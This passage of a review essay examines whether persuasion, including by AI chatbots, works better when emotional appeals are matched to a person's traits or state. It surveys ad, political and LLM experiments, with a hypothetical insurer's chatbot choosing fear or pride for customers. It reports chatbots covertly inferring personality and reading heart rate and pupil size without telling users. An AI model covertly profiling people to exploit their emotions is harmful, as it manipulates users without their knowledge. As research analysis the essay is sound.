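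Krotzek's measure of matching allows other explanations of the warmer feelings. Agreeable people might rate any candidate kindly, which would look like a benefit of matching when they saw the ad aimed at them. The ad about threats might also have been less likeable. If people usually score lower on neuroticism than on agreeableness, low match scores would then go with low ratings even if personality made no difference to which ad worked. The analysis controlled for gender, political interest and party, but not for which ad people had seen.

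Krotzek also found no sign that matching worked by changing people's emotional response. But he measured that response by how pleased or displeased participants felt, and a successful fear appeal should make people feel worse. The measure also could not distinguish fear from sadness. The result casts doubt on the idea that matching ads work by being pleasant, but it does not show whether a well-chosen fear appeal works by making people afraid.

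In *Is Personality Key?*, Decker and Krämer varied the style of political ads. Their 368 participants saw a statement that either agreed or disagreed with their own views, in extraverted or introverted language. The extraverted language had no direct effect, but people's own extraversion influenced how it affected their opinion of the ad. A style that helps with extraverts and hurts with introverts could average out to no effect, so the lack of a direct effect doesn't rule out a benefit from matching ads to personality.

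Agreeing with people's existing views was effective on its own, and Decker and Krämer concluded that matching on personality alone might not be the best approach. When a statement contradicted people's views, introverted wording produced a higher intention to vote for the party than extraverted wording. A campaign with unwelcome messages might therefore do well using the calmer, introverted style for everyone. The experiment varied style rather than emotion, so it can't show whether introverts and extraverts need different emotional appeals.

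### What the persuader wants people to do

Which emotion works best also depends on which outcome is measured. Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, showed this with two experiments during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts. Participants watched a local news programme with a campaign ad in the break. In one experiment, everyone heard a positive script, and some also got uplifting music and colourful pictures of children, meant to arouse enthusiasm. In the other, everyone heard a negative script, and some also got tense music and grainy pictures of violence and drug use, meant to arouse fear. Because the script stayed the same within each experiment, Brader could measure what the music and pictures added.

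| Change when Brader added emotional music and pictures | Enthusiasm | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely intend to vote | +29 points | +8 points (not significant) |
| Keep the same candidate preference | +16 points | −8 points (not significant) |
| Switch to the ad's candidate from a rival or from no preference | −10 points (not significant) | +26 points |
| Recall a news story related to the ad | −13 points (not significant) | +21 points |

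Enthusiastic ads made people more eager to vote and more settled in their choice, while frightening ads persuaded people and drew their attention to related news. The two kinds of ads also had different scripts, so the emotions may not explain all of the difference. The estimated effects may be imprecise because each group had only about 50 to 65 people, and Brader warns that increased motivation after one ad is likely to fade.

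The emotions also changed what people based their choice on. Brader estimated that enthusiasm raised the contribution of people's earlier preferences to that choice from 14 to 37 percent, whereas fear lowered it from 21 to 2 percent and gave more weight to the candidates' positions and personal qualities. Enthusiasm strengthened existing preferences whichever candidate the ad promoted, so an enthusiastic ad for a candidate could harden opposition to her as well as encourage her supporters.

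These results suggest that a campaign could benefit from choosing emotional appeals for each person based on how they plan to vote, rather than on personality traits such as introversion or anxiety. It could send enthusiastic messages to supporters who might stay at home and frightening messages to people who prefer the rival. If success is measured in votes gained, the most effective emotion would then vary because people start from different positions. Brader did not test this strategy, and called for more research on how the success of emotional appeals varies between individuals.

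Anger and sadness can also lead people towards different policies. Rinaldo Kühne and Christian Schemer gave 71 students one of two news stories about a road accident that killed a child, according to the Real Good Center's *This just in emotional news stories can shape our policy preferences*. One story, meant to cause anger, described a drunk driver who sped and then fled. The other, meant to cause sadness, described the driver differently. Anger led students to support punishment, while sadness led them to support policies that would remedy the harm. The difference in facts could explain some of this, since a drunk driver who flees deserves punishment more than a careful one. But a campaigner for tougher sentences would still have reason to stress a different emotion than a campaigner for help for victims, even to the same reader.

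Similarly, fear might persuade Ana to buy her first insurance policy, while pride in looking after his family might stop Ben from cancelling his. If most new customers responded like Ana and most existing ones like Ben, an insurer's chatbot could do better by using fear with the first group and pride with the second than by using the best single appeal with everyone. It would only need to know whether someone already had a policy.

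## How an AI system can learn which emotion to stress

An insurer can look up whether Ana already has a policy, but it has to infer most of the information that might help it choose which emotion to stress with her. It may learn a lasting trait, a passing state, or how she responds to a particular appeal, for example that a message about rising water moves her closer to buying than one about protecting her family. To choose an appeal for her, the insurer needs to know how she responds to each one, so a trait or a state helps only if it predicts that response.

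| Source | What it mostly reveals | What the insurer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Online traces | Traits | Which emotion works best on people with that trait |
| A person's writing | Traits, and the emotion the text expresses | Whether the writer feels that emotion, and which appeal suits it |
| What a person tells a chatbot | Traits, states, knowledge and wishes | Whether people are right about what moves them |
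| Reactions during a conversation | Responses to the appeals already tried | How the person would have responded to the others |
| Body signals | A state of arousal | Which emotion lies behind it, and whether it leads to a purchase |

### Online traces

An algorithm with 300 of someone's Facebook Likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can, according to research cited in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*. The best-known attempt to persuade people using such data used far less of it. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook ad campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, and reports that matching ads to personality produced up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases.

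Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes, but not by personality. The researchers had a database of millions of users' Likes and their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each Like, they averaged the scores of everyone who had it, then used the Likes with the highest and lowest averages to target people high or low in a trait. For example, liking "Making People Laugh" put someone in the extraverted audience, and liking "Stargate" put them in the introverted one.

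A single Like is weak evidence of personality. People with the introverted Likes averaged only a fifth of a standard deviation below the mean on extraversion, and people with the extraverted Likes averaged about half a standard deviation above it. If scores in each audience had the usual bell-shaped spread, only about 58 percent of the "introverts" were less extraverted than average, and about 71 percent of the "extraverts" were more extraverted than average. Matz and colleagues therefore regard their results as a conservative estimate of what fuller profiles could achieve.

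The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to British women. These are the purchases per 100,000 women reached:

| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Women who saw a matching ad were 54 percent more likely to buy than women who saw a mismatched one, though no more likely to click. The campaign reached 3.1 million women but led to only 390 purchases, so matching added about five purchases per 100,000 women.

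The gain is smaller when matching is compared with sending everyone the single appeal that works best overall. If the two audiences were equally large, sending everyone the ads for introverts would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000, and matching would have produced 15.1, a personalization gain of about 11 percent. All of that gain comes from the extraverted women, and the difference between the two kinds of ad among them (117 purchases against 90) could be due to chance.

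The second campaign, for a crossword app, reached 84,176 people and led to 500 installs. People who saw an ad that matched their openness were 31 percent more likely to install the app than people who saw a mismatched one. Among people low in openness, 0.96 percent installed the app after seeing the low-openness ad, compared with 0.41 percent after seeing the high-openness ad. Among people high in openness, the figures were 0.54 percent for the low-openness ad and 0.48 percent for the high-openness ad, which is not a significant difference. An advertiser could therefore have shown everyone the low-openness ad without losing installs.

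In the third campaign, the researchers advertised a puzzle game to an existing audience whose Likes suggested introversion. An ad about winding down after a hard day led 0.37 percent of people to install the game, compared with 0.32 percent for the company's usual ad about intense action. Because the campaign had only one audience, the calmer ad could have worked better on people in general, though additional analyses by Matz and colleagues suggest this doesn't fully explain the difference. All three campaigns matched an ad's style to a trait, so they don't show whether Likes can reveal which emotion moves a person.

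In a 2018 letter to the journal, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the more basic objection that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. Its delivery system tries to show each ad to the people within an audience who are most likely to respond to it, so the introverted women who saw one ad may have differed from those who saw the other. Braun and Schwartz (2024) call this *divergent delivery* and explain that it affects even the tools platforms offer for comparing two ads.

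Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. The design of the first two campaigns partly supports this. If the system had simply shown one kind of ad to keener buyers, that ad would have done better with both audiences. To produce a false matching effect, it would have had to show the introverted ads to keener buyers among introverts and the extraverted ads to keener buyers among extraverts. But a system that seeks a different mix of people for each ad might do that, and only random assignment could rule it out.

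Much of the public concern about these methods comes from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app and claimed it could target American voters by personality. Matz and colleagues mention press reports that a 2016 presidential campaign had used psychological profiles to discourage people from voting, but say it is uncertain whether the reports are true. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the Facebook users whose data it collected. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard and used widely available technology, and that some of the company's staff doubted the reliability of its predictions. Neither inquiry set out to measure whether personality targeting had changed anyone's vote.

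### A person's writing

A language model can guess someone's personality from what they have written or said, without a database of Likes. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the models' guesses with 518 people's answers to a short personality questionnaire. The highest correlation for any Big Five trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One model's guesses were slightly negatively correlated with people's answers for neuroticism, which might seem the most useful trait for choosing a fear appeal.

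The questionnaire had only ten items, so its imprecision may explain some of the disagreement. When the researchers ran one model repeatedly, it gave nearly the same scores each time. An insurer therefore couldn't find the model's mistakes by running it twice.

Writing can also reveal an emotion, but it may not be the one the writer feels. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes the emotion a writer feels, the one the writer expresses, the one a reader attributes to the writer, and the one the reader feels in response. If Ana writes "Great, the river's up again", a model may correctly detect irritation in the sentence even though she is mainly afraid. Most collections of labelled text concern the emotion expressed. To choose an appeal for Ana, the insurer needs to know what she would feel when she reads its message and what she would then do.

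*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested models against people's own words for their feelings. The researchers collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which people named an emotion they felt. They then hid that word and had 14 language models fill it in. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the exact word 31 percent of the time. To give credit for near-synonyms, the researchers also compared the words by their links to eight basic emotions and to positive or negative feeling. GPT-4o's word matched the writer's on all of these 39 percent of the time, and 44 percent when it first saw four similar posts with the emotion words included.

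Some of the errors, such as "angry" in place of "furious", would hardly matter to an insurer. Others might matter more, since the models overused "anxious" and "frustrated" where people had used words such as "disheartened", "irritated" and "panicked". A chatbot that misclassified a disheartened owner as anxious might reassure him about the river when he had given up on affording cover.

A wrong guess can also be plausible. Three emotion experts read 213 posts for which GPT-4o and the writer had chosen different emotion words, without knowing who had chosen which. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. Newer models may guess better, but any reader can learn only so much from a text that fits several emotions equally well.

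The same gap appears when a system can see or hear the person. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) used a model that processes images and text to describe people's emotions as they worked with a robot. The model's descriptions were closer in meaning to observers' labels (a similarity score of 0.860) than to people's own reports (0.693). People gave those reports after the task, so imperfect memory may explain some of the difference.

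*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared the predictions of models trained on observers' labels with speakers' reports of their own feelings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant or unpleasant people felt and about 0 for how calm or agitated they were. When people talked about something personally important, the score for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Losing a home to a flood matters a great deal to Ana, so a chatbot might be good at detecting that she feels bad. But the insurer needs to know whether she is afraid, angry or sad, and pleasantness alone doesn't distinguish these emotions because all three are unpleasant.

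### What a person tells a chatbot

People already tell chatbots a lot about themselves. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) studied the chat histories of ChatGPT users. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, 668 people in the United States and Britain shared more than 62,000 chats. A model trained on the chats predicted traits with up to 60 percent accuracy. How good that is depends on the number of categories, since random guessing would be right half the time with two equally common levels of a trait and a third of the time with three.

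A chatbot that asks questions can learn much more. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a GPT-4 chatbot, then complete a personality questionnaire. The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions:

| Instruction to the chatbot | Average correlation with the questionnaire |
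|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 |
| Rate the user's Big Five traits without letting on | 0.44 |

People found the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the friendly chat, so an insurer's chatbot might be able to ask Ana personal questions without making the conversation unpleasant.

A small experiment with a newer model produced similar figures. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on topics such as a recent mistake and how they had handled it. The chatbot's trait scores correlated with those from a standard questionnaire at between 0.38 (agreeableness) and 0.58 (extraversion), with neuroticism at 0.44. Although the two profiles agreed only moderately, participants rated them as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5 for each trait.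 So an insurer couldn't safely check Ana's profile by asking her whether it sounded like her.

These correlations leave a lot of room for error. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.44 place a person on the correct side of the average about 65 percent of the time, and those with a correlation of 0.12 do so 54 percent of the time. The insurer must then use the predicted trait to choose an emotion. Suppose fear works best on 70 percent of people high in neuroticism, and pride on 70 percent of the rest. A chatbot that is right about the trait 65 percent of the time would pick the right emotion only 56 percent of the time. In the earlier example with Ana and Ben, a chatbot needed to be right two-thirds of the time just to do as well as sending everyone the fear appeal.

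Instead of relying on Ana's personality, the chatbot could ask her what she knows about floods and what she cares about. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model asks such questions when doing so would help. *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand what others believe and want, and the researchers focused on its use in planning what to say.

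In one game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, while the target knows only some of them. The target will choose the persuader's favourite if it learns two particular facts, but a different proposal if it learns everything. The persuader must therefore reveal some facts and hold others back. Sometimes it can see what the target knows and values; otherwise it has to ask.

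In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that answered questions truthfully and always chose the best proposal based on its assigned values and the facts it had. When OpenAI's model o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it succeeded in 65 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for human persuaders. When o3 had to ask about them, it succeeded in only 6 percent, no better than chance, while humans succeeded in 29 percent. In those games, o3 asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed more facts (5.3 per game, compared with 2.5).

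The result changed when people played the targets, using values that the researchers assigned. When the persuader had to ask about the target's knowledge and values, o3 succeeded in 51 percent of games and humans in 34 percent. Seeing this information did not significantly help either of them. Moore and colleagues had to exclude 182 of the 413 games because the target's first choice did not fit the assigned values, so these figures come from the people who followed their role most carefully. In a third experiment, in which people kept their own values, o3 again persuaded better than humans, significantly so when it could see information about the target.

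People may bring up information that the program left out, and rhetoric can sway them. A chatbot might therefore sell Ana a policy without working out which emotion moves her, so its sales figures alone would not show that it had chosen the emotion well. The experiments also suggest that o3 was better at using a profile than at gathering the information for one. Moore and colleagues note that its failure could reflect weak planning or memory rather than a poor understanding of minds. OpenAI released o3 in 2025, and newer models may ask better questions.

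Even when a system asks people directly what moves them, their answers can be wrong. Ana might ask for a plain list of costs, then buy only after reading about water coming through the floor.

### Reactions during a conversation

A chatbot can get evidence of how well an appeal works by trying it and observing the person's response. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured such responses by asking people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each message from GPT-5. About half of the participants barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then moved partly back.

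The researchers also had a language model score how much each of GPT-5's messages relied on emotion. More emotional messages were not clearly more persuasive on average, either in 32 standard conversations or in 750 debates. But people whose views shifted a lot had tended to receive more emotional messages. Perhaps some people respond strongly to emotion, or perhaps GPT-5 used more of it with people who were already changing their minds. The scores also combined all emotions, so they can't be used to tell whether fear moved someone more than pride.

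To find that out, an insurer's chatbot could send Ana a message that appeals to fear, note her reaction, and then send one that appeals to pride. But if people tend to shift most at the start, as the early shifts in GPT-5's conversations suggest, whichever emotion comes first will look stronger. The first message also affects how Ana reads the second, since she may still be picturing the flooded ground floor when the chatbot turns to pride. The insurer could randomize the order across many customers and learn which reaction to a first message predicts a sale after each kind of second message. It would then predict Ana's response from those of people who had reacted like her. It would also have to infer her reaction from what she typed, because customers don't rate their agreement after every message.

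### Body signals

A headset or watch can record reactions that a person never mentions. *Sensed but Not Told* tested whether a chatbot with access to such signals persuades better. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot. Participants had first rated 20 statements about topics such as AI ethics, education and the cost of living, and the chatbot argued against opinions they held.

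In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message appeared, along with the person's resting averages. The researchers prompted it to infer the person's state, choose a tone, and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they could not tell from the equipment which version they were talking to.

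In an earlier check, four judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6 percent of their judgments when the chatbot's replies drew on both the data and the instructions, compared with 15.1 percent for the instructions alone and 2.8 percent for the data alone. The judges assessed whether the replies adapted to an emotion, so these figures don't show whether the chatbot had identified the right one.

For the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot could use their signals. They rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, participants' opinions shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals, though this estimate was imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in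 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

Halfway through, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size, but it received these signals in only one of the two remaining conversations. The chatbot's ratings fell, and the advantage from sensing shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. People's opinions did not move any less. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

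Disclosure may have led people to rate the chatbot lower without making them harder to persuade. But it always came at the midpoint, after two conversations, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the earlier conversations. The ratings dropped suddenly at that point instead of declining steadily, which fits disclosure better than gradual fatigue but does not prove that disclosure was the cause. With only 24 participants, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a real change in how far opinions moved.

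It is also unclear why sensing helped. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the signals, with question marks in 68 percent of its replies compared with 92 percent without them. Conversations with sensing were also slightly shorter. Perhaps people found plain assertions more persuasive, regardless of their heart activity. Each person also discussed a different topic in each conversation, and some topics may have been easier to argue than others. A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions with signals recorded from someone else. If it persuaded just as well, its success would not depend on reading the signals of the person it was talking to.

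Nobody compared the states the chatbot inferred with what participants felt, so the experiment does not show that it read emotions accurately. The researchers treat the signals as ambiguous. Fear and anger can both quicken the pulse, and so can speaking, which participants did while the headset was recording. The chatbot was also instructed to choose a tone, so the experiment did not test whether it could choose which fitting emotion to stress. Even if Ana's watch showed her pulse rising more when she thought about the flood than when she thought about protecting her family, the insurer would not know whether she was about to buy the policy or close the chat.

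## What knowing the person adds to AI persuasion

Suppose the insurer stops guessing and gives its chatbot correct information about Ana, such as her age, her politics and her answers to a personality questionnaire. In several experiments of this kind, researchers gave a language model facts about people and measured how well it persuaded them. Most of the facts came from the participants themselves, so the results show what an accurate profile adds. The researchers never told the model to choose an emotion for each person, but in most of the experiments it could.

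### Ads matched to a trait

The earliest results favoured matching. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people, using GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The researchers gave the models very little information about the audience. One prompt asked only for an iPhone ad for someone "who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In most of the experiments, participants rated messages written for different personalities. More extraverted people rated the extraverted ad more highly, and openness showed the same pattern, but agreeableness did not. Of the 33 matching effects the paper tested, 20 were statistically significant.

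People can find an ad more persuasive without being willing to pay more for the product. When participants each judged several iPhone ads, they were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the ad aimed at extraverts for each additional standard deviation of extraversion. In a stricter experiment, 320 people each saw only one version of an iPhone ad and one of a speech about climate action. They again rated messages matched to them as more effective, but matching had no clear effect on what they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. Matz and colleagues suggest that detecting effects on spending may take larger samples or repeated messages.

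*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) covers only one personality trait, openness. Participants rated ten real political ads from Facebook in Britain and completed an openness questionnaire, and a computer model estimated how well each ad's text would suit people high in openness. The further a person's score was from the ad's, the less persuasive they found it. GPT-3 and ChatGPT then rewrote ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it, and about 800 people rated each model's ads. Each extra standard deviation of distance between the two scores lowered ratings by 0.07 or 0.08 points on a five-point scale for the real ads, but by only 0.03 for ChatGPT's ads and 0.01 for GPT-3's. The GPT-3 effect just missed statistical significance.

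Simchon and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when a campaign reaches millions. They calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more of every 100,000 people. But they count anyone who rates an ad above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded. They did not measure whether anyone's opinion or vote changed.

In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford replotted Simchon and colleagues' data and found that ratings depended far more on which ad people saw than on whether it was matched to them. He concludes that campaigners should concentrate on finding ads that persuade everyone. They would need to test ads to do this, because research by the political scientist David Broockman, which Stafford describes, found that campaign professionals are no better than the public at predicting which ads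 will work.

His comparison is a little unfair to matching, however. Ten ads from a pool of 1,552 probably promoted different causes, and a campaign can't swap its cause for a more popular one. A fairer comparison would set the benefit of matching against the differences between ads for the same cause, which Hewitt's thesis found can be large.

Neither of these 2024 papers tested ads for anxious people, who might seem the natural audience for a fear appeal. Matz and colleagues left out neuroticism because they expected ads for emotionally stable people to appeal to anxious people too. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues included neuroticism in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), an experiment first published in 2024. They had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone ads for people high in openness or neuroticism, and 400 people each rated one of these ads or a human-written equivalent. For GPT-3.5's openness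 ad, purchase intention averaged 4.14 out of 5 among people high in openness and 3.69 among other people. For its neuroticism ad, the average was 3.77 among people high in neuroticism and 4.15 among other people, though this difference was not significant.

These figures compare how different people rated the same ad. Open people may just be keener on new phones, and anxious people may be warier of buying anything. We would have to compare anxious people's ratings of each ad to find out whether they need their own. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people may avoid messages that touch on their worries. If so, a high neuroticism score could be a reason not to frighten Ana.

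### When everyone prefers the same version

The topic can also affect whether matching works. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write messages in Chinese about flu vaccination and smartwatches, with separate versions for people high and low in openness and for people high and low in conscientiousness. In the first experiment, 189 people compared the versions. Matching worked for only one of the four combinations of trait and topic: conscientious people leaned further towards the vaccine message written for conscientious people than less conscientious people did.

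The versions also differed in substance. The smartwatch ad for people low in openness described quick access to health data, calls and payments. The ad for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it does. In a second experiment, with 219 new participants, the researchers told GPT-4 to cover the same main features in both versions. Matching then worked in nearly every case. A third experiment, with 210 people and five new topics, found significant matching effects in 16 of 18 tests.

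This is encouraging for a persuader who wants to vary the emotion but not the facts, because differences in the facts may have hidden the benefit of matching in the first experiment. But the researchers also told GPT-4 to keep the smartwatch ads substantive and avoid flashy language, and that alone could have changed the results.

In these experiments, matching counted as successful if people high in a trait leaned further towards the version written for them than people low in it did, so both groups could still prefer the same version. For a music festival, participants as a whole favoured the extraverted ad by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations. The largest matching effect for any topic in that experiment put the two groups 0.68 standard deviations apart, or about a third of a standard deviation either side of the average. Even if the festival ads had an effect that large, introverts would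 still have preferred the extraverted ad on average, so the organizers could probably send it to everyone without losing anything.

Xu and colleagues call such shared preferences topic stereotypes. People similarly favoured agreeable appeals for disaster relief and conscientious ones for vaccination. For bottled water, people had no clear favourite, so matching is more likely to have divided their preferences there. Flood insurance may be more like the festival. If nearly everyone finds fear the natural appeal for insurance, fear could be the best choice for Ben as well as Ana.

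### True, false and missing profiles

In their last experiment, Matz and colleagues tested whether a matched message beats a generic one, which none of the results so far shows. They had ChatGPT write ads for each of 297 people, based on whichever of three traits was furthest from average in the person's earlier questionnaire. People who first saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic ad. For sneakers, the difference was only $5 and could have been due to chance.

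It is hard to tell how much of the Rome result came from matching. For the generic version, the researchers asked only for "a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", and the example they print is shorter than all three personalized examples. Their ad for extraverts promised nightlife and new friends, which might tempt some introverts too, but no participant saw an ad written for a different personality. The result may also be weak evidence about emotional appeals. Knowing that someone is extraverted may help a travel company guess which parts of a trip that person would enjoy, but not which emotion would make them book it.

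In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, education, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote most participants a message of about 200 words supporting a position on one of four issues. Some messages used between one and nine of the person's own details, some used false details, and some used none. When GPT-4 had details, the researchers told it to tailor its arguments, tone and style to those details without mentioning them. The table shows the extra support each type of message produced, in percentage points, compared with no message.

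| Issue | True profile | No profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average across issues | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, true profiles did not help. The gap between 4.83 and 6.20 could be due to chance, but on China and NATO, messages based on true profiles did significantly worse than those written with no profile. On NATO, the true-profile messages still beat those based on false profiles by nearly five points.

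Messages based on nine facts about a person were also no more persuasive than messages based on one. Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive arguments may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4's picture of what a group believes may be inaccurate. Or GPT-4 may correctly identify the most common view in a group but write as if every member held it, producing messages that feel stereotyped. An insurer's chatbot could make a similar mistake if it appealed to pride with every young father.

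*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* later tested a newer model, GPT-4.5, with real donations. The profile consisted of a person's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants read six short posts for cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Matched posts beat generic ones in one of the two studies, by about a quarter of a cent per post. In that study, each matched post received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for mismatched ones.

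Those averages combine GPT-4.5's posts with posts written by people. The researchers used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both studies but changed the human writers. In the study without a gain, academically trained writers wrote for many different groups. In the study with a gain, members of the public wrote for people like themselves and competed for a cash prize. The human posts may explain the gain, although the researchers found no significant difference between how much personalization helped GPT-4.5 and how much it helped the human writers. In the study with a gain, people rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's generic posts at 4.94 out of 7 and its matched posts at 4.93. Its mismatched posts scored 4.55, so using the wrong profile seems to have hurt GPT-4.5's posts more than using the right one helped them.

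### Profiles in conversation

A conversation gives a model more chances to use information about a person. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. According to Meguellati and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in roughly two-thirds of trials when it had demographic information about the person it was debating. But that figure reflects GPT-4's general debating skill as well as the value of the information. To separate the two, we need to compare GPT-4 with and without the information.

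Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, made that comparison, though only for single messages. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration or on the role of teachers' political opinions in the classroom. It used one of four methods:

- a generic message
- a message based on the person's traits and beliefs
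- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds

All four methods changed opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, but none was clearly better than the generic message. Even letting people supply the reasons that mattered to them did not reliably help. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

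A much larger study did find a smaller benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers tried three ways of personalizing it:

- They added to the model's instructions how strongly the person already agreed with the position, along with the person's own explanation.
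- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political details.
- They trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would change that person's opinion most, using the same information, and sent the reply it picked.

Together, these methods added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None of them added more than 1 point in any study. Conversations moved people's opinions by an average of 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for roughly a twentieth of that. Other changes made more difference:

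| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply information, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
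| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The information result comes from a comparison of eight randomly assigned strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction, which simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible, by 1.37 points. Two psychological strategies did worse than the basic instruction. These were moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values) and deep canvassing (listening and exchanging experiences without judging).

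Strategies that led the models to make more checkable claims tended to persuade more, but the extra claims were often less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have helped, since telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Ana and Ben's insurer can't gain much from supplying more information if it gives both the same facts and changes only the emotion.

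Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a model that chooses a strategy for each person. The information prompt was best on average, but some people may have responded better to another strategy. Selecting replies for each person could not reveal this, because the model chose only between replies written under the same strategy. The models without profiles could also use what people wrote during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure what having the profile beforehand added to anything the conversation revealed.

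In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people felt closer to a chatbot over five days of conversation, but personalization made no difference to this. The study had 992 people talk to the chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot had a summary of each person's answers to a long questionnaire, another had a summary of its previous conversations with them, and a third had no personal information.

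After the first day, people with either personalized version were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people with the ordinary one. The gap then narrowed, especially for those whose chatbot had the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But on the first day, the version with memory had no conversations to remember, only instructions on how to personalize, so the instructions themselves may have put people off. The experiment concerned advice that people had come to discuss, so it is weaker evidence about a chatbot trying to sell them something.

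### Why the results differ

Only some of these experiments compared persuasion with a profile to persuasion without one:

| Experiment | What the writer received | Outcome | Gain over no profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | One trait | Stated willingness to pay | $117 |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | One trait | Stated willingness to pay | $5, not significant |
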